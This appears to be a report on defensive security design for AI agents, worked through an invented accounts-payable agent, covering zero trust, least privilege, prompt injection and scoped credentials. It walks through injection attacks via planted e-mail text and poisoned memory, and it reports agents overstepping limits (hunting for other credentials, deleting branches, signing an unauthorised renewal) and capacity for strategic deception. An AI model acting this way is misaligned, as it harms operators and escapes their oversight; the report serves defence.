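# Security architecture for AI agents: assume-breach design, zero trust and human approval

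## What AI agents do and why their security is designed around failure

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools. It chooses and carries out steps towards a goal that a person has set. For example, an agent can open an invoice, find the contract behind it and queue the payment, whereas a chatbot can only explain the invoice. Security architecture for agents covers everything around the model, including the permissions it holds, the machine it runs on, the actions that need a person's consent and the means of stopping it. Because nobody can guarantee that a language model will always act as its operator intended, much of the current advice assumes that some part will fail and aims to keep the resulting harm small.

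### How an agent works

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that call tools in a loop. For example, when a user asks for a summary of recent e-mails about an event, the agent searches the mailbox, opens the messages and writes a text file, one call after another.

The model at the centre only reads and produces text. At each step it reads its context, which consists of the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and whatever those tools have returned so far. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a mail client or a database. Memory consists of notes that the system stores and puts back into the context later, perhaps during a different task. Credentials are the keys and passwords that prove to other software that a request comes from an account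 with the right to make it.

The rest of this report uses an invented company as its example. The company's accounts agent reads suppliers' e-mails, looks up contracts, edits supplier records and prepares payments. It handles 200 invoices a day averaging $5,000 each, or about $1 million in total. Ten of the 200 invoices include a request to change bank details.

One of the other 190 is a bill for $5,000 that arrives by e-mail. The program that runs the agent copies the message into the context and starts the model. The model produces a short piece of structured text containing the name of the contract-lookup tool and the supplier's number. This text is a tool call, a request to software outside the model, and it has no effect by itself. The program reads the request, attaches the agent's credential and sends both to the contract database, which checks the credential and returns the agreed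 price. The program adds the price to the context and starts the model again. The amounts match, so the model produces a second tool call to prepare a payment, and the payment system adds it to the queue for the evening's bank transfers.

The model did not move the money itself. It produced text, and other software with real permissions acted on that text. Before that software acted, a simple, predictable program could have refused the request. Most security controls for AI agents operate at this point, between the request and the action. The model's context is a weaker place for controls because it contains the supplier's e-mail and the company's own instructions in the same text.

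### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a safety feature in the AI developer's programming agent and gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous.

1. Overeager behaviour. The agent has understood the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve. One agent met a login error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. The accounts agent might find a supplier's record locked and unlock it so that the invoice can go through.
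2. Honest mistakes. The agent misjudges the blast radius, meaning everything that an action or a compromised component can harm. It takes a shared resource for a test copy, say, or edits the wrong one of two suppliers with nearly the same name.
3. Prompt injection. Text planted in material the agent reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions.
4. A misaligned model. The agent pursues a goal of its own.

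The first two need no attacker and are not rare. Anthropic's engineers keep an internal log of incidents, and past examples include deleted code branches, an engineer's access token uploaded to an internal computing cluster, and attempted changes to a live database. The engineers attribute all of these to overeager agents.

Opinions differ somewhat on the fourth cause. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see misalignment in practice, though it tests every model for it. Two months later, six government cyber agencies warned in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, and that agents may behave differently when they are under evaluation. Both statements can be true, because showing that a system is capable of deception does not show that it regularly deceives in daily use. Both were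 published before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation.

An operator who sees a supplier's bank details change at three in the morning usually cannot tell which of the four causes is at work. The good news is that the operator may not need to. Anthropic's engineers conclude that in all four cases the defence is to block the action, and the same reasoning covers permissions. Suppose the company removes the accounts agent's ability to change bank details, and its payment system sends money only to accounts already on file. An overeager agent, a muddled one, a hijacked one and a scheming one now all meet the same refusal. The danger of money going to a new account shrinks from the whole daily million to the ten change requests, worth about $50,000 at the average invoice, and those have to go through some other process. (A little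 more than $50,000, in truth, since one wrongly changed record also redirects that supplier's later payments.)

This kind of limit doesn't prevent bad actions that the agent's remaining permissions allow. The agent can still pay a false invoice from a real supplier, or pay a real invoice twice. Limits also work better against some of the four causes than others. An agent that has made an honest mistake may stop when an action is refused, but an attacker looks for a way around the limit, so designers have to build for the attacker.

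Christodorescu and colleagues use the notion of a trusted computing base, the part of a system on which the security of everything else rests, to explain why making the model more reliable is not enough. In ordinary computers that part is deterministic. A processor that forbids running code from a certain region of memory forbids it every time. A model trained never to do something refuses only with some probability, which shifts with the wording and the surrounding context. If a model used as a gatekeeper correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, attackers can search methodically for the 1% it lets through. Christodorescu and colleagues consider provable defences on such a foundation challenging and "perhaps impossible". They still consider training worthwhile because it makes failures rarer.

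### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

A prompt injection against the accounts agent could be a sentence in a supplier's e-mail telling the agent to replace the bank details on file. If the agent complies, the e-mail's author has used the company's permissions without logging in.

An agent that handles e-mail cannot ignore the instructions in it, because acting on them is its job. A supplier who asks for an order number on the payment slip is giving an instruction, and so are the ten a day who ask it to use new bank details, most of them presumably honest. Christodorescu and colleagues argue more generally that an agent has to let new text change what it does, or it could not even learn how to use a tool from the tool's documentation. On their account, whether a redirection is harmful or useful depends on where the text came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents have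 no dependable way of establishing where text came from.

The confused deputy is an older problem, in which a trusted program is tricked into using its own permissions for someone who lacks them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gave the problem its name and illustrates it with a nearly true story from the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler there had permission to write in its home directory so that it could keep usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

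Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not specify which one it was using for which file. The code that wrote the output was correct until somebody widened the compiler's permissions for an unrelated reason. He proposed passing the permission together with the file name, so that users could direct output only to places where they were allowed to write.

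The accounts agent is in the same position as the compiler. It is allowed to open every supplier contract. An employee in marketing, who is not allowed to open them, asks it what a competitor of her printing firm charges, and the agent looks it up and tells her. Nobody planted any text, and she may have meant no harm. Prompt injection is a very effective way to confuse a deputy, but an open request can do it too.

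The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent similar to this one. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, e-mail and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow inherits all of that access, and can then modify contracts and approve payments. In the logs, the attacker's actions look like the ordinary work of a trusted agent, which delays discovery.

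### Least privilege, zero trust and assume breach

Designing for failure long predates language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder observed that even systems built with security as a main objective had flaws that let users bypass restrictions, and that no complete method existed for keeping such flaws out of large systems. They instead offered eight design principles, which Levchenko was still presenting to computer security students in *Principles* (2017). Two of them recur constantly in writing on agents. Least privilege gives every program and user only the permissions needed for the current job, which "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". Complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were skeptical of systems that save time by remembering the answer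 to an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since.

Corporate networks have mostly relied on strong perimeter defences and a good deal of trust inside them. In *No More Chewy Centers*, a report for the research firm Forrester, Kindervag (2010) criticised this design using the case of Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a software supplier to the American credit bureaus and had access to client passwords. His accomplices kept downloading credit reports for two years after he left, resulting in some 30,000 stolen identities and at least $2.7 million in losses. Kindervag proposed that organisations stop treating the internal network as safe, an approach he called zero trust. They would secure every resource wherever the request comes from, enforce least privilege, and inspect and log all traffic. ISC2's *15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025) credits him with the term,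 but *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to earlier US defence work and to the Jericho Forum, a 2004 industry group.

Rose and colleagues wrote the reference text on zero trust for NIST, the US standards institute. They define it as a set of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions on each request "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". They contrast it with an airport, where passengers clear one checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to the resource it protects. It checks each request against identity, policy and context, rather than granting access based on location or past approval.

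Assume breach means designing a system as if some component is already compromised. The idea entered public discussion at about the same time. In December 2010, Fox News reported that Debora Plunkett of the US National Security Agency (NSA) had told a conference that the agency had to build its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in". Rash (2010), in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, thought this was not new, since good security had always been layered for that reason.

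People now often treat assume breach and zero trust as the same idea. NSA's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) lists "assume breach" as one of the guiding principles of zero trust, and Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) includes it in the definition. It is useful to distinguish them. Assume breach is a premise in which the designer supposes that the accounts agent is already following a stranger's instructions and asks what it could do by tonight. Zero trust is a rule about access that follows from this premise. Under it, the payment system checks the agent's request this afternoon even though it accepted one this morning. The premise also requires protections that access rules can't provide, such as logs the agent cannot alter and payments the company can recall. Human approval is one of several controls, and it may fail too. Users of Anthropic's programming agent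 accept 93% of its permission requests, and the company's engineers worry about approval fatigue, in which people become less attentive when they face many mostly harmless requests.

Zero trust, as companies commonly practise it, can also fail to stop a hijacked agent. The identity check blocks a thief using a stolen password on an unknown laptop, but a hijacked accounts agent passes because it is the real accounts agent, running where it should with a genuine credential. Anthropic concedes that traditional access controls will not prevent agents from misusing legitimate permissions. Security then depends on how few permissions the agent has and whether the check examines what each request would do.

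### The position of the six cyber agencies

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced the Australian guidance on 1 May. CISA and the NSA wrote it with the national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, so every member of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing partnership contributed.

The agencies tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and, until standards and testing methods mature, to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". They want security teams to manage agents within their existing frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. They say no agent should have broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. For repetitive work, organisations should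 consider whether a simpler solution, or dropping the process, would carry less risk.

The restriction to low-risk tasks is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document. The agencies note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and they recommend that high-stakes actions require a person's approval as well as agreement among several agents. An organisation that followed the restriction would never give such actions to an agent. Perhaps the agencies expect many readers to disregard it, though they also say that some of the controls exist to keep an agent approved for low-risk work from drifting into something riskier. They argue from hypothetical scenarios and give no failure rates, so the restriction is expert judgement rather than a measured result.

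Taken literally, it would leave the accounts agent with little to do. It clearly excludes preparing payments and editing bank details, and it may also exclude matching invoices to contracts, since contracts contain confidential prices.

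## Deciding what to treat as compromised

A company that gives an agent real work despite the agencies' warning has to decide which parts of the system to distrust. The established method is threat modelling, in which designers work out before release what could cause harm and how. Under the assume-breach premise, it has four steps.

1. List the assets worth protecting, the components of the system, and the entry points through which outside text or software gets in.
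2. Suppose that an attacker controls one of the components. Repeat this for each of the others.
3. Trace what the attacker could read, change or send from there.
4. Where the harm is unacceptable, add a control that keeps working while the attacker holds that component.

Step 4 rules out some popular controls. For example, telling the model to ignore suspicious e-mails doesn't help once an attacker decides what the model does. A limit enforced by the payment system still works, because it doesn't depend on anything the model writes.

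The accounts agent's assets are the company's money, its confidential contract prices and its supplier records. The inbox is the obvious entry point, but outside text also arrives in scanned contracts, in the descriptions that come with third-party tools, and in notes the agent saved last week. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the source code of programs that run agents, finds such places by drawing a boundary wherever untrusted data meets a privileged operation. It attaches a yes/no question to each boundary, such as whether a text is safe to place among trusted instructions.

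OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends starting with separate pieces, such as the credentials or the machine the agent runs on, before moving to the whole system. It then advises designers to trace each path from untrusted text to a consequential action (one that is costly, hard to reverse, or affects people or systems outside the task) and find the independent limit that stops it. Any path without such a limit needs a new control.

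### Going through the components

The table applies steps 2 to 4 to the accounts agent. The sandbox in the last row is an environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach.

| Component the attacker controls | What the attacker can do | A control that would still hold |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Propose any tool call, in every task | Limits inside the payment system |
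| The context of one task | Steer that task with a planted sentence | Permissions that cover only that task |
| Memory | Plant a false note that returns in later tasks | A record of each note's origin, and a ban on changing bank details because of a note |
| A tool | Return false contract prices, or new instructions | A second source for important figures |
| A credential | Call the payment system without going through the agent | Keys that expire quickly and open one service |
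| Another agent | Report that a supplier has passed verification | The same checks a stranger's claim would get |
| A supplier of the model or its software | Send a harmful update to every copy at once | Tests before each update, and limits in somebody else's software |
| The sandbox | Reach the host machine and its contents | Keys and logs on a different machine |

A backdoor trained into a model, a poisoned memory and a single hijacked task can all leave the same trail of tool calls but need different repairs, as Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Deleting the attacker's e-mail doesn't remove the false note from memory, and replacing the model doesn't remove a malicious plug-in. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a bad tool can run harmful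 code and can also inject prompts, because whatever it returns goes into the model's context.

How designers group components also affects which attack paths they examine. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) divides a healthcare system into eight zones of trust and checks each element using STRIDE, a standard list of six kinds of threat, including spoofed identities and stolen privileges. It treats data crossing between zones as a possible attack path and data moving within a zone as secure. This saves a great deal of work, but it exempts data flows within each zone from the assume-breach premise. A company that put the agent's memory and its payment tool in the same zone would never examine the path between them.

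Assuming one compromise at a time also misses attacks that combine several. In Matsuoka's main scenario, a widely shared plug-in or memory record contains a dormant instruction. Months later an ordinary-looking e-mail activates it, and agents with the right credentials delete files and backups across the organisation. Matsuoka looks for sets of controls that together block every route to the damage, and finds that neither scanning the model nor filtering its inputs is enough alone. Experiments have demonstrated the individual steps, but he found no public record, up to 5 August 2026, of an attack that completed the whole sequence. The eight components in the table make 28 pairs, but a company could probably get most of the benefit from considering a few, starting with memory and task context, which Matsuoka's scenario combines.

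### Five kinds of risk as a checklist

Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies sorts the risks of AI agents into five categories, which make a reasonable checklist once the tracing is done. The agencies use a hypothetical procurement agent to illustrate the first category, but the other four apply to that agent too.

- Privilege. Does the agent hold more access than its present task needs? The procurement agent does, which is why compromising one minor tool was enough.
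- Design and configuration. Does anything check permissions when each request arrives? The organisation checked only at launch. In a similar scenario about customer support, the attacker exploits stored approvals and then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, because little separates them.
- Behaviour. What might the agent do that nobody intended? The agencies imagine an agent that must keep systems running and therefore turns off security updates to avoid restarts. A procurement agent under pressure to clear invoices might likewise stop looking up the contracts.
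- Structure. What else relies on the agent's output? Other agents came to trust the procurement agent's actions without checking them, so a compromise can spread.
- Accountability. Could an investigator work out afterwards who caused a payment? The logs show only a trusted agent doing its job. Dividing the work among several agents can make this harder, because each may record only a fragment of the decision.

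The categories overlap, and the agencies attach no likelihoods to them, so the list is better for finding omissions than for setting priorities. A component-by-component procedure will miss the structural question most often. The agencies call component-level analysis insufficient because many risks come from interactions between parts rather than a flaw in any one of them. They recommend adding System Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that starts with the losses to avoid and works back through how the parts control one another.

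### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Many developers will never write a full threat model. Two short tests give them a quicker answer, at least about prompt injection.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), by the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, lists three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker who supplies text it reads can have it fetch the data and send it out. Willison recommends avoiding the combination altogether. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security.

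Agents that combine all three capabilities are easy to find. According to *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, Microsoft's security analysts found all three in OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own machine. OpenClaw put the model, which reads untrusted content, in the same security domain as the software that executes its tool calls with full system privileges. A successful injection therefore bypassed authorisation entirely. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security vendor Sophos, reports that agents in businesses often have all three. The claim is plausible, even though Sophos sells protection against such risks, because an agent that handles e-mail can easily acquire them all.

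Suppose the company removes the accounts agent's ability to send messages or make web requests. The agent now passes Willison's test, but a planted sentence can still make it replace a supplier's bank details. The payment system then sends the supplier's money to the attacker, even though no private data has left the company. Willison (2025) concedes in a later blog entry, *Prompt injection*, that the trifecta covers only data theft.

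Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, closes this gap by widening the third condition. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it allows an agent no more than two of these properties in a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

A session here is a stretch of work that begins with a fresh context. An agent that needs all three properties should not run on its own. It needs a person's approval or some other reliable check.

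The accounts agent has all three. The company could drop A by accepting e-mail only from known suppliers, though a thief may have broken into a known supplier's mailbox. It could drop B by running the agent on a test copy of its records, but then the agent could not make real payments. The remaining choice is to restrict C, so that the agent prepares payments and a person releases them.

Meta borrowed the name from a 2019 rule for the Chromium browser, which Willison quotes in *Chromium Docs* (2025). The rule lets Chromium's programmers combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. They can comply by rewriting the code in a safer language and keeping everything else. Designers of agents have no equivalent option because no language model is yet safe in that sense, so they have to give up a capability or add supervision.

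The Rule of Two misses harm that involves no attacker. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so invoice processing can continue. If this agent reads only the company's own records, it has B and C but not A, so it satisfies the rule. The vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, but the agent has committed the company to a contract nobody authorised. Meta lists agents' mistakes and excessive privileges among the risks its rule does not cover.

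Willison praised the rule but objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things could do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that do not matter, such as those inside a sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend on somebody's judgement of which systems matter, and that judgement is a large part of a threat model.

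Memory causes a further problem, because the rule counts properties one session at a time. Suppose the agent reads strangers' e-mail on Monday and saves a false note. On Tuesday, in a session with no e-mail, it reads the note and changes a supplier record. Tuesday's session satisfies the rule unless the designer counts the agent's own notes as untrustworthy input.

### What the accounts agent could lose

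Neither test gives an amount, but OpenAI proposes three measures that help to find one. The reachable surface is everything an agent can access, do or contact. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with the controls in force. The maximum completed effect is the worst outcome the agent can produce before somebody or something else must decide.

If the accounts agent has standing access to the payment system, the worst outcome is losing a full day's payments, or $1 million. If nobody notices for five days, the loss is $5 million. That is if the attacker only diverts payments the company was going to make anyway. If the agent can also create new payments, the company could lose whatever is in its bank account.

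Now suppose that each task comes with permission to pay one registered supplier up to $10,000, and that the payment system enforces the limit. A hijacked task can lose at most $10,000, which is 1% of the day's total. An outsider would also struggle to collect the money, because it can go only to an account the supplier has registered.

But $10,000 is the blast radius of a single task. An attacker who controls the model, or a memory that every task reads, can abuse all 200 tasks and take up to 200 × $10,000 = $2 million a day. That is twice the legitimate total, because the limit for each task is twice the average invoice. The company therefore needs either a daily ceiling as well or a limit for each task that matches the price in the contract.

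Payment limits also don't protect the contract prices. If any task can open any contract, one hijacked task can read them all. OpenAI makes a similar point about an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Even if each reply needs approval before it is sent, the agent has already read sensitive records, and the information may escape by another permitted path.

### Why layers must fail independently

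Payment limits reduce the loss from a successful attack. Companies also add layers of defence so that fewer attacks succeed, but they can easily overestimate how much a second layer helps.

Take two controls that each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%, so 10 attacks in 1,000 get through. Suppose instead that a shared weakness defeats both controls in 5% of cases. Each still misses 10% overall, which means that each misses about 5.3% of the remaining cases (0.05 ÷ 0.95). The share that gets past both is then

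0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053,

or about 5.3%. That is 53 attacks in 1,000 instead of 10. A third control with the same weakness would barely help. It would reduce the independent figure to 0.1% and leave the other at 5.0%.

A company that tests each control separately will measure 10% in both situations. To see the difference, it has to run both controls against the same attacks and count how often both fail.

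Controls in agent systems often share weaknesses. The same wording may get past two filters built on the same language model. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary of an invoice is relying on the agent she is supposed to check. Matsuoka adds the case of backups that the agent's own credentials can alter, where a single compromise destroys both the data and the means of recovery. Combining different kinds of controls is safer. Frontier Model Forum recommends supplementing detection with fixed limits outside the agent's reasoning, where manipulated text cannot override them. For example, a payment limit does not depend on an e-mail's wording, so a sentence that gets past a filter has no effect on it.

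Even the 10% figure is less reliable than it looks, because attackers adapt. Willison reports that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attackers who could keep adjusting their attempts succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Repeated attempts also help attackers. If 1% of attempts succeed and each is independent, an attacker who sends 100 e-mails has a 63% chance that at least one works.

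### Choosing what to trust

Taken literally, the assume-breach premise would rule out every useful system, because permissions offer no protection if everything that enforces them is compromised. For example, a payment system's $10,000 limit is worthless if the payment system is compromised along with the agent. Logs and the screen on which a clerk approves payments are also unreliable if they are compromised.

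Designers choose a small core to trust, called the trusted computing base, and assume that an attacker may control everything else. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026), a paper on agents that test other systems' security, assumes that a determined attacker will eventually be able to run any code in the agent's environment. Its design treats that environment as malicious and isolates it from the host machine and the wider infrastructure, so the agent can keep the broad powers its job requires. Defences against manipulation of the model are still worthwhile, but the system's safety doesn't depend on them succeeding.

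Published designs differ on whether the model belongs in the trusted core. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes the model's weights and standing instructions, along with the tool sandbox, the key store and the index of company documents. Including the model is odd, because the survey also advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. *AGATE* (2026), a system for checking agents' actions as they run, leaves the model out and gives no weight to its statements that an action is safe or approved.

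*AGATE*'s choice is clearly better for protecting the company's money. The core can consist of the payment limits, the list of registered suppliers, the store of keys, the logs and the approval screen, none of which needs a language model. Contract prices are harder to protect, because the model has to read a contract to compare it with an invoice. If an outside provider runs the model, the provider also receives the price and, as Matsuoka notes, can keep what customers send it without a backdoor.

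Any flaw in a trusted core can defeat every protection that relies on it, so the core needs far more testing than the rest of the system. The core is also larger than it looks. *AGATE* acknowledges that its core depends on parts of the host machine, including the software that intercepts tool calls and the channel that delivers genuine approvals. Those dependencies remain even when the rest of the agent's software is kept out of the core.

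A core simple enough to test thoroughly can apply only simple rules. The payment system can check the supplier and the amount but not whether the goods arrived, so it will pay a false $4,000 invoice from a registered supplier. Staff will ask for exceptions, and each one adds code to the core. But OpenAI warns that controls which get in the way of legitimate work push people towards less governed tools, so refusing every exception is also risky.

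The company could keep its prices away from the model by having an ordinary program compare each invoice with the contract and return only "match" or "no match". The company would also have to trust, test and maintain that program.

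## Giving each agent an identity and the smallest useful permissions

A $10,000 limit on each task works only if the payment system can identify which agent is making a request and which invoice the request is for. Otherwise the company can only set one limit for everything the agent does, and a single hijacked task can use up the allowance for the other 199 tasks. Each agent therefore needs an identity it can prove and permissions limited to its current task.

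### One payment request from start to finish

In NIST's reference text on zero trust, Rose and colleagues separate the policy decision point, which decides whether to allow a request, from the policy enforcement point, which sits between the requester and the resource and carries out the decision. A company can then keep its rules in one place and put an enforcement point in front of every system that needs one.

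Suppose the accounts agent has read a $5,000 invoice from a printing firm and wants to prepare the payment.

1. The program that runs the agent signs the request with a cryptographic key belonging to this running copy of the agent. The model never sees the key, so it cannot leak it.
2. The enforcement point in front of the payment system holds the request and passes its details to the decision point.
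3. The decision point checks the signature, then compares four things with the company's policy: the identity (this copy of the accounts agent), the task (this invoice), the resource (the printing firm's entry in the payment system) and the context (the time, the amount already spent on this task, any alarm about the agent).
4. The enforcement point forwards the request or refuses it, as the decision point has instructed.
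5. A log that the agent cannot alter records the request, the decision and the result.

Since a hijacked agent signs correctly too, the signature only establishes which permissions apply, and the policy has to do the rest.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies a system that can allow or deny an agent's request, modify it, demand stronger authorisation or defer the decision. Deferral suits requests that may be legitimate but that the available information does not explain, such as replacing a password outside the usual maintenance window. The paper defines the system's requirements and leaves the implementation to others.

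### Whose identity and whose authority

The quickest way to set up an agent is to give it an employee's login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of its identity specialists, says this has quickly become common. If an agent that pays invoices uses a clerk's password, the log records the payment under the clerk's name, and nobody can establish later whether she made it. The company also can't block the agent's access without blocking hers. The same problems arise when an employee runs an agent on her own computer under her own account. The post recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and tying them to the person or system that operates it.

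If all the company's agents shared one account, the clerk's name would stay out of the log, but an investigator still could not tell the agents apart, and each agent would have the permissions of all the others. Separate identities are useful even for two copies of the same agent, because the company can then stop one suspicious task and let the remaining invoices go through.

Giving the agent its own identity doesn't settle whose authority it uses. If it acts with the authority of whoever is asking, the marketing employee can't use it to get a competitor's printing prices, because she isn't allowed to open those contracts herself. This prevents the confused deputy problem. But the same agent becomes very powerful when the finance director uses it, and Noyan (2026) points out in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that an attacker can wait for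 a task from a highly privileged user. When invoices arrive overnight, there is also no user whose authority the agent can use.

An agent with its own permissions can work unattended, but anyone who can send it text may be able to use those permissions. The safest arrangement is to let an agent acting on a person's request take only actions that the task requires and that both the person and the agent are permitted to take. When no one has made a request, the agent uses its own permissions, which should be very narrow.

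### Short-lived credentials and repeated checks

Many agents use an API key, a string of characters that lets anyone who has it use an online service. NIST's specialists object that such a key doesn't prove who is using it, usually grants access to the whole service, and is often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs. If a key is valid for a year, someone who steals it could use it for up to a year.

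A credential for one task might work for 15 minutes and for one supplier. The company can also bind it to a private key that stays with the agent, so that a stolen copy is useless without the key. But the company then has to run a service that issues these credentials all day. That service becomes part of the trusted core, and payments stop when it breaks down.

Short-lived credentials help mostly against theft. They offer less protection against a planted instruction, because the agent can act on it within seconds of reading it, while the credential is still valid.

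Systems also differ in when they check permissions. A check at every call can account for changes since start-up, such as a supplier the company has suspended or money the agent has spent, which a check made only at start-up would miss. Start-up is still a good time to decide which credentials the agent receives, because, as Noyan argues, an agent cannot misuse a credential it doesn't have, however capable it is. Checks at each call then control how the agent uses the credentials it was given.

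### A policy for the accounts agent

The following pseudocode limits an invoice task to one registered supplier, $10,000 and 15 minutes. An ordinary program outside the agent opens the task and uses the order number to look up the supplier.

```
When the invoice program opens a task:
    grant.agent    = this running copy of the accounts agent
    grant.supplier = the registered supplier for this order number
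    grant.balance  = $10,000
    grant.expires  = now + 15 minutes

When a request arrives under this grant:
    decision = REFUSE

    if the signature belongs to grant.agent
       and now < grant.expires
       and nobody has cancelled the grant:

        if the request is "read contract"
           and contract.supplier == grant.supplier:
            decision = ALLOW

        if the request is "prepare payment"
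           and payment.supplier == grant.supplier
           and payment.account == the account on file for grant.supplier
           and 0 < payment.amount <= grant.balance:
            grant.balance = grant.balance - payment.amount
            decision = ALLOW

    write the request and the decision to the log
    return decision
```

The policy denies any request it doesn't explicitly allow, so kinds of request that nobody anticipated fail. For instance, it denies any edit to a supplier's record, including the ten daily changes of bank details. It keeps a running balance because a per-payment limit alone would let the agent pay $9,000 five times. It lets the agent read only this supplier's contract, so one hijacked task can no longer collect every supplier's prices.

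The policy also allows a payment of $9,900 on a $5,000 invoice, because access checks cannot stop an agent from misusing a legitimate permission. The company can add a rule that the payment must match the contract price, but a fine-grained policy is hard to write and harder to keep up to date. Partial deliveries, late fees and bills in euros would each need another rule or a person's decision. The policy as written also rejects a $12,000 invoice and a legitimate task that waits 20 minutes for a clerk.

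### Passing permissions to sub-agents

Agents often hand part of a task to other agents. The accounts agent might start a sub-agent to read a 90-page contract and report the price. The sub-agent needs read access to that one document for perhaps five minutes, and no access to payments.

A sub-agent's grant must not include any permission its parent lacks or outlast the parent's own grant. Sub-agents that can make payments must also draw on the parent's balance. Otherwise, an agent with a $10,000 limit could give five sub-agents a $10,000 limit each, and together they could spend $50,000 even though each individual grant looked correct.

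The decision point also needs a record of how each grant came about, for example:

```
invoice program -> accounts agent:  one supplier, $10,000, until 14:15
accounts agent  -> contract reader: read one contract, $0, until 14:05
```

Each issuer signs its own line, and the decision point checks the whole chain before allowing a request. Cancelling the first line cancels the second. An investigator can follow the chain back to whoever started the task. NIST's specialists mention an emerging specification, Transaction Tokens, which is meant to carry such information along a chain of people and agents so that authority narrows with each delegation.

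A chain of grants limits what each agent is allowed to do, but it doesn't prevent an agent from being misled. If the contract contains a planted sentence, the sub-agent may wrongly report that the printing firm is owed $9,900, and the accounts agent may pay the firm using the authority it already has.

### Letting software choose the permissions

The accounts agent does much the same task 200 times a day, so the company can write its permissions policy by hand. A general office assistant gets a different task every few minutes, so writing a policy for each one is impractical. Companies have usually given such an agent access to everything its department might need.

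Noyan tested a way of choosing permissions automatically. The system grants a permission only if it passes three checks. The first is a fixed limit on the permissions each department can have. The second is a classifier, a small language model that reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs. The third is a set of rules against risky combinations, such as reading the company database and sending e-mail outside the company.

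The test used 600 invented office tasks from six departments of a fictional company, with 15 possible permissions. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. Each permission was worth one, two or three points according to its risk, so an agent with all 15 had 31 points. The table shows how much of that total each arrangement removed.

| Arrangement | Share of the 31 points removed |
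|---|---|
| All 15 permissions for every task | 0% |
| Department ceiling alone | 27.9% |
| Classifier alone | 84.2% |
| Ceiling and classifier | 84.4% |
| All three layers | 84.4% |

The department ceiling is the more realistic baseline, since few companies give every agent every permission. Relative to that baseline, the classifier removed 78% of the remaining risk points.

However, an arrangement that granted no permissions would score 100% on this measure. With the ceiling and the classifier together, 23% of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. At that rate, 46 of the accounts agent's 200 daily invoices would fail or send somebody a request for more access. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for practical use that required fewer than 10% of tasks to lack a needed permission and an average precision (the share of granted permissions that tasks needed) of at least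 0.90. No setting met both conditions.

The classifier was better at avoiding excess. Of the 4.85 points that an average task kept, only about 0.5 came from permissions it didn't need. The classifier has 355 million parameters and took about 14 minutes to train on one modest graphics processor. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger commercial model that Noyan gave six examples, had almost the same overall accuracy. It left fewer tasks without permissions they needed (11%, against 21% for the classifier at comparable settings) but granted unneeded permissions on more tasks (42%, against 23%).

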